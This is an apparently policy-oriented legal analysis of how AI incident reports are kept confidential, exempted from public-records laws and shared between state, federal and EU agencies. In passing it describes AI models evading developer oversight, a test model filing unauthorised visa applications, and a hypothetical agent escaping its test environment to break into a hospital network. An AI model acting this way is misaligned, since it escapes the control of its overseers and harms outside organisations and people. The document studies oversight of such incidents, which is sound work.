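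On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries "confidentially", but SB 53 uses that word only for the summaries.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send Cal OES those summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries cover risks such as a model evading the company's oversight before anyone outside the company has used it. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that provision among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Giving Cal OES confidential summaries instead of publishing the assessments was therefore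 part of a political compromise.

The exemption for employee reports instead protects the identity of the people who write them. It covers reports from staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Few people at any company do that work, so a detailed account of a problem could easily reveal who wrote it, even without a name.

California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any law that limits public access to government records. To justify exempting these reports, the legislature found that information in them "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is a good reason to withhold some reports for a while, but a weaker reason to withhold all of them permanently, because the response to an incident eventually ends and many reports will contain nothing dangerous. One practical advantage of a blanket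 exemption is that developers know when they file that no official will later have to judge which sentences are safe to release, perhaps without the technical knowledge to do so. That assurance would be more useful if California's form asked for enough detail for developers' candour to make a difference.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts incident reports and internal-use risk reports from public records requests, including copies that the responsible office in the Department of Financial Services sends to another governmental entity. California's SB 53 lets Cal OES share reports but has no equivalent provision for copies. Its exemption probably still applies when another state agency holds the report, but it does not mention the separate statute that governs records requests to the California Legislature. Neither state can exempt a copy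 held by a federal agency, because federal law governs requests for it.

New York's limits on who in government may read internal-use reports are looser than California's. The office must take "reasonable" precautions to limit the reports to staff "authorized to know" the information. A manager could authorise a whole department under that wording, while California's test requires a specific need.

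The Illinois General Assembly enacted the broadest exemption from public records. It covers the three kinds of document that California exempts, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that reach the state. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's transparency rules. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same version to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. The exemption for unredacted audits therefore protects documents that the state has no clear right to receive.

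The public-records exemptions in both laws cite the wrong section. New York's refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under Section 30 of its act, but that section doesn't concern employees, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Judges often correct obvious drafting errors, but they also tend to read public-records exemptions narrowly. Until the legislatures fix the references, a requester would have a reasonable argument that the exemptions don't cover these reports.

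| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt documents | Incident reports, internal-use risk reports, employee reports | Incident reports, internal-use risk reports | The same as California, plus unredacted audits and auditors' papers |
| Who may read internal-use reports | Staff with "a specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" | Staff with "a specific need to know" |
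| Copies sent to other state bodies | No separate rule | Expressly exempt | No separate rule |
| Expiry of the exemption | None | None | None |
| First yearly summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

None of the three legislatures set an end date for its exemption. Open-government groups in New York have been campaigning against permanent exemptions for business records in general. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support* (2026) backs a bill that would make companies reapply periodically to keep the records they submit to state agencies out of public view. Companies can now get a blanket exemption that lasts indefinitely. The groups' reasoning applies at least as well to AI incident reports, whose most dangerous details often go out of date quickly.

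New York has a way to publish more without passing another law. The New York State Legislature's text authorises the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, for example for information gathered after a critical safety incident. The office could require a developer to publish an account of an incident after repairing the fault.

### The European Union

The AI Act has no blanket exemption for incident reports, but Article 78 requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential to protect several listed interests. These include trade secrets, security, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and criminal or administrative proceedings. The authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it properly.

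Despite a general duty of confidentiality, the Commission may have to release a particular document when someone requests it. Regulation 1049/2001 gives people and companies in the EU a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold, including those received from outside. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations or personal privacy. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. When only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. The exceptions last up to 30 years, but those for privacy, commercial interests and certain classified documents can last longer.

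A European requester can therefore argue that the public's interest in knowing about a dangerous incident outweighs the developer's commercial interest in keeping it secret, an argument that would fail in California. Such arguments rarely succeed, and the courts have made them harder in cartel and merger cases by letting the Commission presume that everything in the file is confidential without checking each page.

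It is unclear whether that presumption would cover AI incident reports. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release much of a clinical study report that the drug company PTC Therapeutics had submitted to get a medicine approved. The company had challenged the decision, but the court held that the agency did not have to presume the report confidential. Like a clinical study report, an AI incident report contains safety information that the law requires a company to submit. But an incident report may also become evidence in an investigation, as happened after OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach. The AI Office has a strong reason to withhold a report while an investigation is open, but it would find it harder to justify withholding all of it once the investigation closes.

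### Reports to US federal agencies

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request a federal agency's records. Four of its nine exemptions are the most relevant to incident reports. Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Since 2016, an agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure.

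| FOIA exemption | When it applies | What it might protect in an incident report | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: classified information | An official has properly classified the information under an executive order | Intelligence about an attacker; weaknesses in a government system | The government rarely owns or controls a company's own account |
| 3: another statute | A statute requires withholding, or sets criteria for it | Whatever that statute covers | An executive order or a White House statement is not a statute |
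| 4: confidential business information | The information is a trade secret, or is commercial or financial, comes from outside government and is confidential | Test methods, safeguards, details of an unreleased model | Embarrassing facts are not necessarily commercial |
| 7: law enforcement | An agency compiled the record for law enforcement, and release could cause one of six listed harms | Evidence in a criminal inquiry; details that could endanger someone's life | The agency may have collected the report for safety or intelligence purposes |

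The Freedom of Information Act has no exemption for information solely because releasing it would be dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy wanted to withhold maps and data showing how far explosions at a weapons depot might reach. It relied on an exemption for agencies' internal personnel rules, which lower courts had interpreted broadly to cover sensitive security information. The Supreme Court held that the exemption covered only personnel matters. To withhold a report on how to defeat an AI model's safeguards, an agency therefore has to use another exemption.

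Exemption 4 is the most natural fit for a company's technical details. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The agency no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. But the information must still be commercial, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that information is not commercial merely because releasing it would have commercial consequences. The design of a company's test environment probably counts as commercial, but the fact that its AI agent broke into a hospital's network probably does not, even if the company would lose customers over the news.

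The same appeals court ruled in 2014 that Exemption 7 allowed an agency to withhold flood maps for two dams on the Mexican border, because publishing them might help someone attack the dams. The court treated preventing attacks as a law-enforcement purpose. That precedent would help an agency withhold details of a power station's unpatched control system, but it would help much less with a report about a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory.

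Congress can avoid these difficulties by exempting the reports from disclosure in the reporting law itself, which would bring them under FOIA's Exemption 3. It did this for cyber incident reports in the critical-infrastructure reporting law.

#### A report to the Super Intelligence Force

No such statute backs the demands of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called disclosing and fixing incidents a national security obligation. The task force's statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties. Exemption 3 therefore does not cover a report merely because a company sent it to the task force.

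The task force may not be subject to FOIA. The Act does not apply to White House bodies whose only function is to advise and assist the President. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the appeals court in Washington held that President Reagan's task force on regulation, which the Vice President chaired and several cabinet members joined, was not an agency under FOIA. If the AI task force only coordinates, its own files may be presidential records, which the public cannot request until five years after the President leaves office. But if it orders companies to disclose and fix incidents on its own authority, it looks more like an agency, and officials strengthen a requester's case when they insist that reporting is mandatory.

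The members' home departments are clearly agencies, and each may have its own copy. The exemption that applies could depend on which agency holds the copy. A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, so a copy at the NSA could fall under Exemption 3 even though Congress has passed no law on AI incident reports. A similar statute lets the Director of National Intelligence protect intelligence sources and methods, although a company's account of its own accident doesn't fit that description well. If the FBI opened a criminal inquiry, it could withhold its copy under Exemption 7.

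Another possibility is CISA's programme for protected critical infrastructure information, which takes only voluntary submissions. Because no statute backs the White House demand, a developer could argue that its report was legally voluntary, even if the task force called it mandatory. The developer would have to send CISA a copy and ask for protection, and the report would have to concern the security of infrastructure.

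For most reports, Exemption 4 would therefore be the main basis for withholding information. It could protect the company's test methods and safeguards, and officials could classify any weakness they found in the government's own systems. Plain facts, such as when the incident happened and what the AI agent did, would have the least protection. A developer would be wise to mark the commercially sensitive passages and get a written assurance of confidentiality before filing. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must generally notify a company before releasing information it has marked this way, which gives the company time to object or sue.

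### What developers publish, and what they may remove

SB 53 keeps incident reports private but makes developers publish two other kinds of document. A *transparency report* accompanies each new or substantially modified model, and large developers must summarise their risk assessments in it. A *frontier AI framework* explains how a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the public can read the plan without learning whether the developer has ever used it.

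A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have adopted almost identical rules.

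Suppose a developer's framework explains how it would detect someone copying its model weights. The developer could replace that passage with the note "Detection methods for weight theft, withheld because they would help an intruder avoid them." A reader would then know what kind of information was missing and could judge whether the reason made sense, which a bare label such as "confidential" would not allow. But the developer only has to describe a redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it may say less if even admitting that a particular safeguard exists would help an attacker.

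Trade secrets are the easiest ground for redaction to overuse, because the company initially decides what counts as one. CalMatters (2025) calls trade-secret claims a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their AI models. SB 53 gives Cal OES no routine right to inspect the unredacted originals. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a published document does not comply, and the five-year rule should preserve the evidence. But someone would first have to suspect that a redaction was improper without seeing the redacted text.

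Illinois will partly address improper redaction by giving auditors access to unredacted versions of published documents, although a developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. An auditor could still discover that a redaction hid something that wasn't sensitive, such as a missed deadline.

These rules apply only to documents that developers publish, so they do not entitle a developer to redact part of an incident report to Cal OES. A developer seldom needs to, because it can leave many details out of "a short and plain statement".

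### California's yearly report

The public will learn about the incident reports mainly from a yearly report by Cal OES, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027. Each report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a frontier developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing.

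This list omits the victim's cybersecurity. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network through a flaw the hospital had not yet repaired, Cal OES could leave out the flaw on public-safety grounds. That argument would be harder to make for a small software company, though a published hint about the flaw could hurt it just as much.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor but does not separately require the office to publish it. The report should still become public in practice, because it is not one of the exempt documents and Cal OES lists its reports to the Legislature on its website.

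No report had appeared by August 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of reports that state agencies must submit, listed the due date but no filed report. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page did not list an AI incident report either, and neither page included a draft or an outline of the categories the office intends to use.

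Those categories matter beyond the first year. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that early decisions, including how to triage information about incidents, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The reporting rules may also change, since Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

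The first report could be nearly empty. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the damage threshold "an exceptionally high bar" for a basic reporting requirement. Cal OES has already decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below it. A count of zero would identify no one, but it would confirm that none of the widely publicised AI incidents of 2026 had led to a report that Cal OES counted.

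Agencies in New York and Illinois will also have to include in their yearly reports anything they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with any changes to the law they recommend. An agency could therefore explain a common type of failure without tying it to a particular incident.

### Why anonymity fails with six developers

Removing a company's name hides its identity only if several other companies fit the same description. Suppose six developers are subject to the law and Cal OES reviews five incidents in a year. Outsiders could learn most or all of the six names, because New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements with them. If Cal OES published only the number of incidents, an outsider who considered every developer equally likely would have a one in six chance of guessing which one was behind a given incident.

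The number five alone tells readers very little, so suppose Cal OES adds the month, the type of test and the kind of victim:

| Incident | Month | Type of test | Kind of victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | Hacking | Software company |
| 2 | March | Hacking | University |
| 3 | June | Hacking | Software company |
| 4 | September | Web browsing | Government agency |
| 5 | September | Hacking | Software company |

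If the month is the only detail given, only the June incident has a unique description. Adding the type of test separates the two September incidents, so three of the five are unique. Also adding the kind of victim separates the two March incidents, so all five are unique.

The same result is likely for other sets of five incidents. Twelve months, two types of test and three kinds of victim give 72 possible combinations. If incidents fell into them at random, the probability that five incidents all had different descriptions would be 71/72 × 70/72 × 69/72 × 68/72, or about 87%.

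Outsiders may be able to identify an unnamed developer by comparing a unique description with what they already know. For incident 4, release dates might suggest that only four of the six developers were testing new models in September, which would raise the chance of a correct guess from one in six to one in four. If only two of those four make models that can operate a web browser, the chance rises to one in two. If one of the two has already admitted that its model strayed onto a government website, a reader can be fairly sure which developer it was.

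Rival developers can more easily work out who filed a redacted report because each knows which incidents it reported itself. Public denials also reduce the number of possible filers. If five of six companies truthfully announce that they filed no reports, the sixth filed all of them.

Statistical agencies usually handle this problem with a *minimum cell size*, leaving blank any table entry that counts fewer than a chosen number of cases. A minimum of three would remove every monthly count in the example, since no month has more than two incidents. Cal OES would also have to remove the count of four hacking tests, even though it meets the minimum, because a reader could subtract it from the total and recover the single web-browsing test. The count of three software companies has the same problem, because it leaves two incidents for two blank categories, so each must have one. In the full table,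 every combination has exactly one incident, so only the total of five would remain. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses a minimum of 11, which would remove the total too.

Three separate state reports will make the problem worse, because developers will often have to report the same incident in all three states. If California published incidents by month and New York published them by kind of victim, readers could start matching entries across the two tables. The three agencies would need to agree on their categories to prevent this.

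How much Cal OES can publish depends partly on what "anonymized" means, which SB 53 does not define. If it only means removing names, the office could publish quite detailed categories, as long as it still combined the incidents in some way. If it means that no reader could work out who was responsible, the office could publish little more than a total. The list of required omissions favours the first reading, because it covers trade secrets, cybersecurity and safety but not a developer's reputation.

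Cal OES could also publish details that are more useful and less revealing than the months and victims of incidents. Readers would learn more from a statement that several incidents involved test environments with an unintended internet connection, particularly if the office combined several years of reports. However, the state's form does not require developers to explain which safeguards failed.

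### The State Department visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic did the opposite, naming itself but not the organisations affected. According to Aydogan, the company told the State Department on Thursday 8 October about the 20 visa applications its test model had filed, all but one in August. On Friday Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems involved. Axios identified the State Department the same day. A department official provided the number of applications and the months in which they were filed.

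The victim was identified in less than a day, without any table or calculation, because the department had its own record of the applications and an official was willing to discuss them. When an AI agent affects an outside organisation, at least two organisations can usually describe what happened, and a confidentiality rule that binds one may not bind the other.

Cal OES would face the same difficulty in reverse. After the press coverage, readers of a state report could tell that a line reading "August, web-form test, federal agency" referred to Anthropic. This incident is unlikely to appear in California's yearly report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. A more serious incident probably would appear, and it would also get more press coverage.

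Naming the department seems to have done little damage. The official said the department had processed none of the applications, and Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped. The name also gave readers information they needed to judge the incident, since "government systems" could have meant anything from a public web form to a military network. Anthropic would have had a better reason to omit the name if the form had contained a flaw that others could exploit, at least until the department fixed it.

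A public-records request for the same facts would probably have taken much longer, and the department could have withheld part of the file. A federal immigration statute makes records "pertaining to the issuance or refusal of visas" confidential, and agencies can cite it to withhold records under Exemption 3. The department might argue that the statute covers the 20 forms, although it is debatable whether an incomplete application that no official processed pertains to issuing or refusing a visa. Exemption 4 might cover the parts of Anthropic's message that explained how its test environment worked. The department would have a much harder time withholding the number of applications and the months they arrived, since those are facts about its own website.

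## Passing reports to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies

Public-records exemptions keep an incident report from the public but do not stop one government agency from giving it to another. An emergency-management office that learns of a stolen model or an AI-run cyberattack will probably want help from the FBI, which may in turn want help from the National Security Agency (NSA). In *onward sharing*, the agency that received a report passes it to another agency, legislature or government. American law mostly allows onward sharing but rarely requires it. The rules are much stricter for warnings that intelligence agencies want to send back to state officials and developers, because those warnings are often classified.

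### Following one report

Suppose in February 2027 an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and breaks into a hospital's network. Equipment fails and a patient dies, which makes this a critical safety incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The developer's engineers know which software flaw the agent used. The NSA has secret evidence that a foreign government's hackers are using the same flaw.

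| Sender and recipient | Is sharing required, allowed or forbidden? |
|---|---|
| Developer to the police or another suitable authority, while patients are still in danger | Required within 24 hours |
| Developer to the state agencies | Required within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California |
| Developer to the Super Intelligence Force | The White House demands it, but no statute clearly requires it |
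| Cal OES to the FBI | Allowed, after Cal OES considers certain risks |
| FBI to the NSA | Generally allowed |
| NSA to Cal OES or the developer, with the secret evidence | Forbidden unless the reader has a clearance and needs to know |
| NSA to Cal OES or the developer, with a sanitised version | Allowed |

The 24-hour warning can go to any law-enforcement or public-safety agency with jurisdiction, so the FBI might hear about the hospital before Cal OES does. SB 53's rules on onward sharing name only Cal OES and California's attorney general. A police department that received the warning could pass it on under its ordinary powers.

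Federal agencies can easily share a report once one of them has received it. The 2025 executive order that directed agency heads to review their classification practices also directed them to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records between agencies. The 2022 law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make the reports it receives available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. That law would apply to the hospital's report, if the hospital is large enough, but not to the developer's report to California.

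### California's "strongly consider" standard

Under SB 53, Cal OES or the attorney general "may transmit" incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do so, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces.

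The word "may" lets officials decide whether to pass on a report. If Cal OES received a report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model's weights, it could lawfully choose not to tell the federal government.

"Strongly consider" requires officials to weigh the four risks but leaves the decision to them. They can find all four serious and still send the complete report. SB 53 does not require them to record their reasons, remove sensitive passages, warn the developer or get a promise of confidentiality from the recipient. A developer could ask a court to order Cal OES to consider a risk it had ignored, but the court would be unlikely to replace the office's judgement with its own. The developer would also probably learn of the transfer only after it had happened.

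The standard may not favour withholding reports. If the hospital's software flaw also exists in military clinics, concern for public safety and national security is a reason to send the report quickly. Trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity are more likely to be reasons for withholding all or part of it.

The list leaves out two considerations that could matter. Officials do not have to consider whether sharing an employee's report would reveal who wrote it, although other whistleblower protections still apply. They also do not have to consider the victim's cybersecurity, except where it affects public safety or national security.

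SB 53 treats the federal government as a single recipient, so the same standard applies whether Cal OES sends a report to CISA, which mainly defends networks, or to the CIA. The list of recipients omits cities, other states, foreign governments and private companies. The statute does not expressly bar Cal OES from sharing reports with them, but the office would need another legal basis, and a court might read the list as complete.

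The sharing provision also omits the confidential summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models. SB 53 lets people with "a specific need to know" read them, which might include a federal analyst, but the phrase more naturally refers to the office's own staff. The odd result is that California has clear permission to tell federal officials about an AI agent that has killed someone, but not about a developer's assessment that one of its models might soon evade its controls.

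Cal OES receives AI reports through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which state law requires to include representatives of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. SB 53 does not specify whether showing a report to one of these representatives counts as transmitting it. Cal OES should assume that it does, and consider the four risks before giving them access to the files.

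It should also ask outside agencies for a written promise of confidentiality. California's Public Records Act expressly preserves an exemption when an agency shares a document with another government body that agrees to keep it confidential. A promise cannot override the federal Freedom of Information Act, but it would at least require the recipient to tell its staff how to handle the report.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

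New York also lets the office that receives reports decide whether to pass them on. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which investigates financial crime and routinely works with prosecutors. The department therefore has more experience than an emergency-management agency in deciding when a company's filing should go to law enforcement.

The Illinois attorney general receives every report from the start, so no one has to decide whether to pass reports to that office. Developers know this when they file. In California, developers report to an emergency management agency without knowing whether a prosecutor will ever read the report.

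Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office and national authorities to exchange confidential information and issue warnings, and does not override duties under national criminal law to hand over evidence. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries only under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality, a condition SB 53 does not include.

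Article 78 refers to foreign regulators, which would not normally include an intelligence agency. Within the EU, it is less clear whether intelligence agencies can see reports, because each member state remains responsible for its own national security. If the AI Office sends a report to a national authority, that country's law largely determines whether its intelligence service can see it, so access to the same report could differ between member states.

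European reports contain far more than the four fields in California's form, so American officials may want them. Article 78 would make it hard for an American intelligence agency to get the AI Office's copy. The simplest course would be to ask the developer, which wrote the report and is generally free to share it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor. A report to the task force therefore reaches senior intelligence, defence and consumer-protection officials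 at the same time.

According to Aydogan, the task force called reporting an obligation in its statement of 9 October but named no penalty. The following week the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", Stan reported.

A legal basis for the obligation is hard to find. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence agencies and does not regulate companies. AI executives signed an accord with Trump in September that he has called "morally binding", but a court would not enforce a moral commitment.

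A large developer would still take a risk by ignoring the demand. The government buys AI services, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. Officials can also create problems for a company in ways that reporting rules don't cover. The demand's legal weakness matters more to smaller developers, and to a company's lawyers deciding how much detail to include.

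#### The reporting system

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Michael in charge of designing its reporting system. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also adopted its charter that day. Adopting the charter started a 120-day work period, ending on 12 February 2027. According to Stan, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

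Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with AI companies in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. By then the task force was also urging agencies to treat companies that reported more leniently. A White House memo dated 7 December asks agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to volunteer information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). The memo is much more consistent with a voluntary system than with the obligation discussed in October.

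Confidentiality depends most on which agency receives a report first. If the Defense Department does, officials who can classify information will see the report immediately, and other agencies may have to ask them for it. If CISA does, developers could seek the protection it gives to voluntary submissions about infrastructure, and CISA could then send the NSA only the parts the NSA needs.

Sending a report to a technical agency would not necessarily keep it from the White House. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence tests AI models and helped write the federal guidance on incidents. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

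A more ambitious design would add a power to investigate. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response and demand the information it needs to find the cause. The task force has asked for this notification, but without a statute it cannot compel a developer to answer follow-up questions.

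The federal government had a firmer legal basis in 2024. Under an executive order by President Biden, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness, to require developers to report on large training runs, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. The Act let the government compel answers and made it a crime for officials to disclose information companies had submitted in confidence. The reports covered developers' plans and tests more than their accidents. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never completed a proposed rule to make the reports quarterly.

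#### Relations with the states

State officials may hesitate to send reports to a federal government that has opposed their laws. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, following an executive order Trump signed the previous month. A report that revealed confusion about SB 53's definitions could help the department argue that the law is unworkable. SB 53 does not list this among the risks Cal OES must consider, but the office can still take it into account.

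Michael's system could also replace reporting to California, because SB 53 lets Cal OES accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, even if that rule is only a "guidance document". A developer that chose this route would break California law if it then failed to follow the federal document. California could therefore enforce a federal request that carries no penalty of its own.

### What the federal guidance recommends

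Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued their guidance on AI incidents the day after the task force gave Michael the job. The guidance divides incident management into five stages, and the last, "Report", has separate practices for affected parties, government and the public. A developer that has told the NSA about the hospital therefore still has to deal with the hospital and consider what to tell the public.

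*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance is aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The public is least likely to notice failures in these systems. Much of the guidance concerns test environments, and *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing them.

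A report would be more useful if the developer prepared for it. The agencies recommend that developers set criteria for judging how severe an incident is, rehearse their reporting, and give outsiders a way to report an AI agent's behaviour to the developer. Such a channel would help a hospital that noticed strange activity on its network and did not know which company to call. Developers should also collect and keep evidence while responding to an incident, so that they can answer investigators' questions later.

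The agencies have not yet agreed on a severity scale. They list severity scores as future work, while warning that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and still disagree about whether to report the same near-miss. This is a serious weakness for an intelligence agency looking for a pattern across companies, because a developer that files no reports might only have set a higher threshold.

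The guidance also lists notification as a voluntary practice, while the task force described it as an obligation. These two federal statements came within eight days of each other. A cautious developer will treat notification as obligatory. There is still no official definition of what the task force wants reported, so the guidance's definition of a control incident is the obvious one to use.

### Getting a warning back

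The NIST workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which are often confused. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, in more than one direction, among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The state laws establish incident reporting but do little to establish information sharing.

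American election officials have already experienced this problem. Russian hackers targeted state election systems in 2016, but the Department of Homeland Security did not formally notify the chief election officials of 21 targeted states until September 2017. The department said it had told the owners of the affected systems earlier, but these were often contractors or other parts of the state government. Few election officials had security clearances, which made it harder to brief them on the intelligence. In March 2018, when the department was trying to fix this, only about 20 of roughly 150 officials had full clearances.

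The same could happen with an AI incident. In the hospital example, the NSA's evidence about foreign hackers would help Cal OES judge how urgent the report was and help the developer work out whether anyone had stolen its agent's tools. But the NSA cannot simply send the evidence to either of them.

#### Why so few people can read it

State employees can hold federal clearances only if a federal agency sponsors them. A 2010 executive order normally limits their access to the Secret level, unless the sponsor finds a specific need for more. Clearances are most common in state intelligence centres and police units, so the person who reviews AI reports at Cal OES, or at a financial regulator in New York, may not have one.

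Governors are an exception. They can read classified information without a background investigation if they sign a nondisclosure agreement and officials find nothing disqualifying. They cannot extend this access to anyone else. California's governor could therefore learn that a foreign service was exploiting the hospital's flaw but be unable to explain to the head of Cal OES why the matter was urgent.

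A developer's staff usually get clearances through a government contract, and the company needs an approved facility to store classified documents. Most large developers now do some classified work, so they probably have a few cleared employees, but those employees may not work on incident response. Clearances are normally limited to US citizens, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the engineer who best understands a failed safeguard may be ineligible.

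A company with only one cleared employee may still be unable to act on classified information. If the NSA tells that employee which log entries point to the foreign hackers, the employee cannot tell the engineers why they should search for those entries, and even asking for the search might reveal the secret. The company also needs at least one instruction that an uncleared person can act on.

#### Unclassified extracts

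The usual solution is to share a sanitised version. Intelligence agencies often write a report with a *tear line* and put a version without the most sensitive details below it. Readers with a lower clearance, or none, receive only the text below the line. The hospital's version might name the software, describe the flaw and recommend an update, without mentioning the hackers' nationality or how the NSA knew about them.

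An extract like this is enough to fix the flaw, but it is less useful for deciding whether the developer should look for a spy among its staff, since that depends on who the hackers are. An extract can also expose its source, even if it contains no names. If the NSA learned about the flaw from a message that only five people had read, an accurate warning could show the hackers that the message had leaked. Officials may have to delay the warning or make it vaguer until they have another source they are willing to reveal.

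#### Temporary access

When an extract would leave out too much, an agency can sometimes grant temporary access to the classified information. It may give a person interim eligibility after preliminary checks, while the full investigation continues. For a single briefing, it can arrange a "read-in", in which people sign nondisclosure agreements and hear the classified information without getting a lasting clearance. Federal agencies gave state election officials one-day read-ins in February 2018.

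Read-ins work best when officials know in advance whom they need to tell. An agency can prepare one for a conference of election officials, but arranging one at midnight for a developer's security team is harder. Governments could do much of this work before an incident by choosing two or three people in each state office and at each large developer and starting their background checks. This would cost little and would give the NSA someone to call. The agency would still need to prepare an extract for engineers on the developer's team who have no access.

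#### Originator control

Two officials may be unable to share a classified document even if both are cleared to read it. *Originator control* means that the agency that produced classified information must approve each further transfer. Under the current executive order, an American agency that receives another's classified information can normally pass it to a third agency whose staff meet the access rules, but it must ask first if the originator has marked the document as requiring its permission. Suppose the NSA gives the FBI its evidence about the hospital under this marking. The FBI could not brief a Cal OES official with the necessary clearance until the NSA agreed.

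The marking protects fragile sources and encourages agencies to share information they would otherwise keep to themselves. But it causes delays, particularly when the information came from an ally whose permission the NSA also needs.

Developers have no comparable control over their own reports. A company that sends a report to California cannot require Cal OES to ask before forwarding it, and California cannot impose that condition on the FBI without an agreement. The state and federal agencies most likely to handle these reports could sign a short memorandum that lets the first recipient object to further transfers, except in an emergency. SB 53 permits such an agreement but does not require one.

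### Will intelligence agencies exploit reported flaws?

The NSA helps defend American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, and a report about an unpatched flaw is useful for both jobs. If the affected software is popular abroad, the NSA might prefer that the flaw go unfixed for a few months. Critics of mandatory reporting fear that governments will exploit reported flaws instead of getting them fixed, leaving everyone who runs the software exposed.

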